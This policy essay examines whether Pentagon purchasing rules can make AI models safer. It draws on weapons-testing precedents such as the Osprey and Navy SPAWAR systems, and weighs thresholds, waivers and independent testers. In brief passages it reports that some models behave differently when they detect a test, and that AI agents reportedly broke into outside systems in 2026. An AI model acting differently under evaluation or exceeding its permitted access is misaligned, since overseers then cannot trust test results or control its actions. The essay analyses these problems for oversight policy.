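There is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) for AI, especially for open-ended uses. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Silicon Valley also struggles to determine whether AI works in real use. Weapons programs usually have written thresholds, so it was plain in 2000 that the Osprey had missed its reliability requirement. If an AI contract requires only that a model be "reliable", the supplier can dispute almost any finding that it failed. This makes enforcement less likely, although an agency could write a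 numerical threshold into the contract for a narrow use.

Models also change faster than people can test them, which makes enforcement less likely. Lugo and Davis point out that a model's performance can shift even when no one updates it, because the conditions of its use change. A test result describes one version under one set of conditions, so anyone who dislikes the result can easily say it no longer applies. Anduril did this when it said the Army's memo on its command network described an outdated version. An agency could insist on keeping the version it tested, but it would then fall behind on new capabilities.

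Some AI models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, a problem weapons testers rarely face. A truck's brakes work the same way whether or not an evaluator is present. If a model answers 30,000 test questions without a serious failure, that supports a failure rate below one in 10,000 only if the model behaves the same way in real use. If it is more careful when it detects a test, the true rate could be much higher. Testers can make the test more like ordinary work and keep monitoring the model afterward. But until they can show that these methods are enough, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, and a requirement to pass protects people less.

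The people harmed may also have no influence over the buyer. The Osprey, Ajax and the IVAS headset hurt the military's own personnel, but an AI error may harm someone applying for a benefit, or a civilian near a wrongly chosen target. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by *+972 Magazine* into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10 percent, or about 3,700 people, were wrongly flagged, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Weapons have always killed bystanders too, but when a fault kills a service's own members, their colleagues, families and representatives can press the buyer to act, and enforcement is less likely without that pressure.

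Suppliers of AI models earn most of their revenue elsewhere, so withholding payment is a weaker threat against them than against a company that builds fighters for the government. AI contracts are a small but fast-growing part of military spending, Gledhill notes in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it risked losing the government as a customer. Other companies seem more eager to keep that business. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, technology companies were offering the White House ideas to keep federal contracts going. On balance, the suppliers' other customers make enforcement less likely, but the government still has influence over them.

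An agency's freedom to switch models also shrinks as it builds its work around one of them. Suppose it sets up 20 automated workflows, and rewriting and retesting each for a rival model would cost $100,000. Switching would then cost $2 million, so the agency has no financial reason to switch over a fault that costs it less. With 1,000 workflows, switching would cost $100 million. Enforcement is therefore most likely early on, when the buyer knows least about the model. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil did not yet allow users to build AI agents or connect it to their inboxes, but the Pentagon had started training sailors to build agents in July, so this dependence may grow soon.

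### The Navy's information systems

An AI model costs less to reject than a fighter aircraft, but buyers have more trouble finding out whether they should reject it. The closest older precedent is a set of Navy information systems that GAO examined in 2001. The Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command (SPAWAR) bought the Navy's radios, networks and similar equipment. These systems cost far less than ships and could become obsolete within 18 months.

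SPAWAR had 21 programs in low-rate production, and for seven of them it had bought more than half of the planned total. GAO examined eight programs in detail. The Navy had installed systems from seven of the eight, and GAO found performance problems and trouble working with other equipment in all seven. It concluded that problems in six had hurt the fleet. GAO chose programs with large early purchases and did not compare them with systems that the Navy tested first, so the audit does not show how much trouble earlier testing would have prevented.

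The largest early purchase was of the Digital Wideband Transmission System, a radio link for voice, video and data. SPAWAR approved the entire planned quantity before operational testing was complete. Interference from the radio could cut off a ship's GPS navigation, and the crew had to shut down an air-search radar for the radio to work. The Navy turned the radio off on its first deployment with an amphibious group, went back to the older system, and did not use the new one for nine months. Another system, which passed information to ships' combat systems, could break down for up to 12 hours. Operators had to reset it every two hours instead of once a day.

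SPAWAR's commander admitted that his command had lacked adequate controls. But he said some problems were to be expected with new systems, and that supplying the fleet quickly was "worth the risk." Officials on the Navy staff said the fleet would rather have a system with 75 to 80 percent of its capability now than wait for all of it. They also warned that if SPAWAR was slow, ships would buy their own equipment, which might not work with everyone else's. Agencies that are slow to approve AI similarly risk having staff buy their own. One official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

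On repair costs alone, the commander had a good case. Fixing the Digital Wideband radio would cost $4.3 million, about 11 percent of a $40 million program. But that figure leaves out the danger to a ship that loses its navigation or has to turn off a radar. The commander also argued that buying early was low-risk for proven commercial technology, but his officials agreed that none of the eight systems was entirely commercial. Each had military requirements that needed realistic testing. A commercial chatbot that an agency uses to rank targets also has military requirements that need realistic testing.

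The Navy responded by introducing a checklist for early purchases and agreeing to record its reasons for them, but it did not agree to stop buying a system that failed. Because the systems were cheap and soon obsolete, the commander accepted more risk instead of demanding more evidence. AI buyers could reason the same way, so low sunk costs may not make them strict.

### Can purchasing rules make AI safer?

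Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In comments republished by the institute, she said the commercial models in the Pentagon's 2025 contracts would likely not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical military work. She was worried about security as well as accuracy. She considered an independent assessment essential because a company, or an adversary who tampers with a model, can push its answers toward a particular view. She accepted that some experiments might not need one.

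Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that engineers can't show a system is safe enough until society has decided how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the routine risks of living. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives and regulators to help set such limits for AI. They argue that AI companies now set their own limits and cite a race with China to justify weak ones.

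This is a strong argument against letting suppliers set the standard. But defense thresholds are less strict than they sound. Under MIL-STD-882, which Khlaaf and Myers West cite, a chatbot with a High risk could still go into use if a senior official signed for it. Khlaaf was also commenting on models from mid-2025. Newer models are far more capable, which may resolve some of her doubts about accuracy but not her point about tampering.

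Others expect procurement to raise safety standards well beyond the military. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that a large enough customer can change what a whole industry makes. The US military is the world's largest single customer, with a budget of $916 billion when they wrote, and foreign suppliers also adopt its standards to sell to it. The paper cites the military's cybersecurity certification scheme, which sets three levels of protection and verifies that contractors comply. A similar scheme for AI would need no new regulator, because companies would have to meet the standard to win contracts.

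The military probably has less influence over AI companies than its total budget suggests. Lugo and Davis put its fiscal 2026 portfolio for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion, about 1.5 percent of $916 billion, and much of that is for drones and other vehicles. Even so, the Pentagon has obtained contract terms it cared about. All eight companies in the May 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use". In October the Pentagon issued guidance on using AI purchases to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Purchasing power can therefore probably influence AI companies, but whether it raises safety depends on what the buyer wants. The Pentagon has used it to remove suppliers' limits as well as to impose its own.

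Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely and quickly, and welcome the removal of many old barriers. But they argue that waivers cannot make up for a shortage of engineers, computing power, data and tests. The Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up cybersecurity approval of new models, which can take 12 to 18 months, but keep a separate, independent test of whether a model does its job. They oppose using a model in a targeting cell if it has never demonstrated its accuracy against human analysts.

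That comparison with human analysts conflicts with the view of Khlaaf and Myers West, who reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. If two analysts make independent mistakes, both will be wrong about only 2.6 percent of objects (0.16 × 0.16), so a second analyst catches most of the first one's errors. A newer model that also reached 84 percent may repeat its errors when run a second time. Matching human accuracy is therefore a sensible minimum for usefulness, but an agency needs a separate limit on the harm that errors may cause.

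Kane and Chaudhry's approach suits AI best, because automated tests of a model cost less than tests of an aircraft. But better tests alone would not be enough. DOT&E was able to find serious faults in the Littoral Combat Ship, and Congress kept buying the ship.

### What would make a requirement binding

An agency can comply with most existing rules by testing a system and reporting the result, however bad it is. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand also relies on reporting. According to Vincent, it would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours. They would also have to report worrying behavior by a model within seven days of judging it material. The bill could reveal faults that buyers would otherwise miss, but it would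 not require a model to pass any test.

Congress could instead forbid further purchases until a model passes, as it did with the Airborne Self-Protection Jammer. Users may then have to do without a helpful product that narrowly misses a threshold. Programs may also postpone the test. SPAWAR's commander told GAO that programs put off operational tests until they were likely to pass, because the tests were pass-or-fail and a failure could mean cuts or termination. Meanwhile, SPAWAR approved more early purchases. A requirement to pass would work only if new purchases were frozen until the test, so that programs gained nothing by postponing it.

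Waivers would also need limits. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to cancel, restructure or recertify a weapons program that exceeds its budget by too much. POGO (2026) says the Pentagon has escaped strict enforcement, and wants any program with a second critical breach to need reauthorization from Congress. The House defense bill for fiscal 2027 includes two of the three changes POGO asked for, while the Senate committee's bill does not change the act. A similar rule for AI would make repeated waivers harder, but Congress is slow enough that a model could be obsolete before lawmakers voted on it.

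An agency can also enforce a requirement more easily if the test comes before the contract, when it has no workflows to rebuild. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would have suppliers run their models through benchmarks before the Pentagon awards a contract, and would add $10 million to a testing and research budget of $10 million. The added money is just over 1 percent of the $800 million combined ceiling of the four 2025 contracts. But according to the proposal, benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars. At $2 million each, the increase would cover only five models.

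The main objection to testing first is delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that treating AI as something that needs more research, rather than wide adoption, will hold back useful work such as drafting contracts and predicting maintenance problems. This is a good reason to keep tests short for low-risk uses. GAO found in 2025 that leading companies save time by testing repeatedly during development and involving testers early. GAO based 13 recommendations for weapons testing on such practices, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

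Someone other than the supplier and the program office has to run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund testing centers at universities and federally funded research centers, some of which already do classified evaluations, but they don't say how much this would cost. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another possible tester, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is a civilian agency. It will grade models in selected areas using data that others do not have, which should make it harder for suppliers to train their models for the test.

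A civilian agency may not have the classified data needed to test a model for military work, and evaluators still lack mature methods for testing general-purpose models. The tester would also need protection from budget cuts, since Hegseth reduced DOT&E's staff without changing the law that created it. Even a law may not be enough, because by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three AI bodies that Congress authorized: a testing "sandbox", an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee.

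Publishing test results could put more pressure on an AI company than on a traditional weapons maker. A bank or hospital that reads about a failed government test may choose another model, and those lost sales could be worth more to the supplier than the government contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions. DOT&E's annual reports are a precedent for publication, and the direct cost is mostly the staff time to write an unclassified version. The main objection is that adversaries could exploit the faults described, which may be one reason the White House has worked with AI companies on secret safety measures. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing whether a model passed and for which uses, while keeping the methods of attack secret.

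Payment can depend on results too, as when the KC-46 contract made Boeing pay for a new vision system. An AI contract could set a maximum error rate for a named task and reduce the price if the model exceeds it. Suppliers would probably charge more to take on that risk, and might improve the measured score without making the model safer. More simply, an agency could pay only for what it uses, so that suspending a model also stops the payments. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has too few acquisition officers who can write such contracts.

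The threat to stop using a model is most believable when the agency has a second supplier ready. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Keeping two available means paying to connect, secure and test both. An agency would also need to move real work between them occasionally, or it might discover during an emergency that the second model cannot do the job. Strict requirements could reduce the choice of suppliers, because the cost of complying can keep smaller companies out, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI could also reduce it, because it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon may do with their technology. That rule could exclude a supplier whose model is safer, or one that is more open about what its model cannot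 do.
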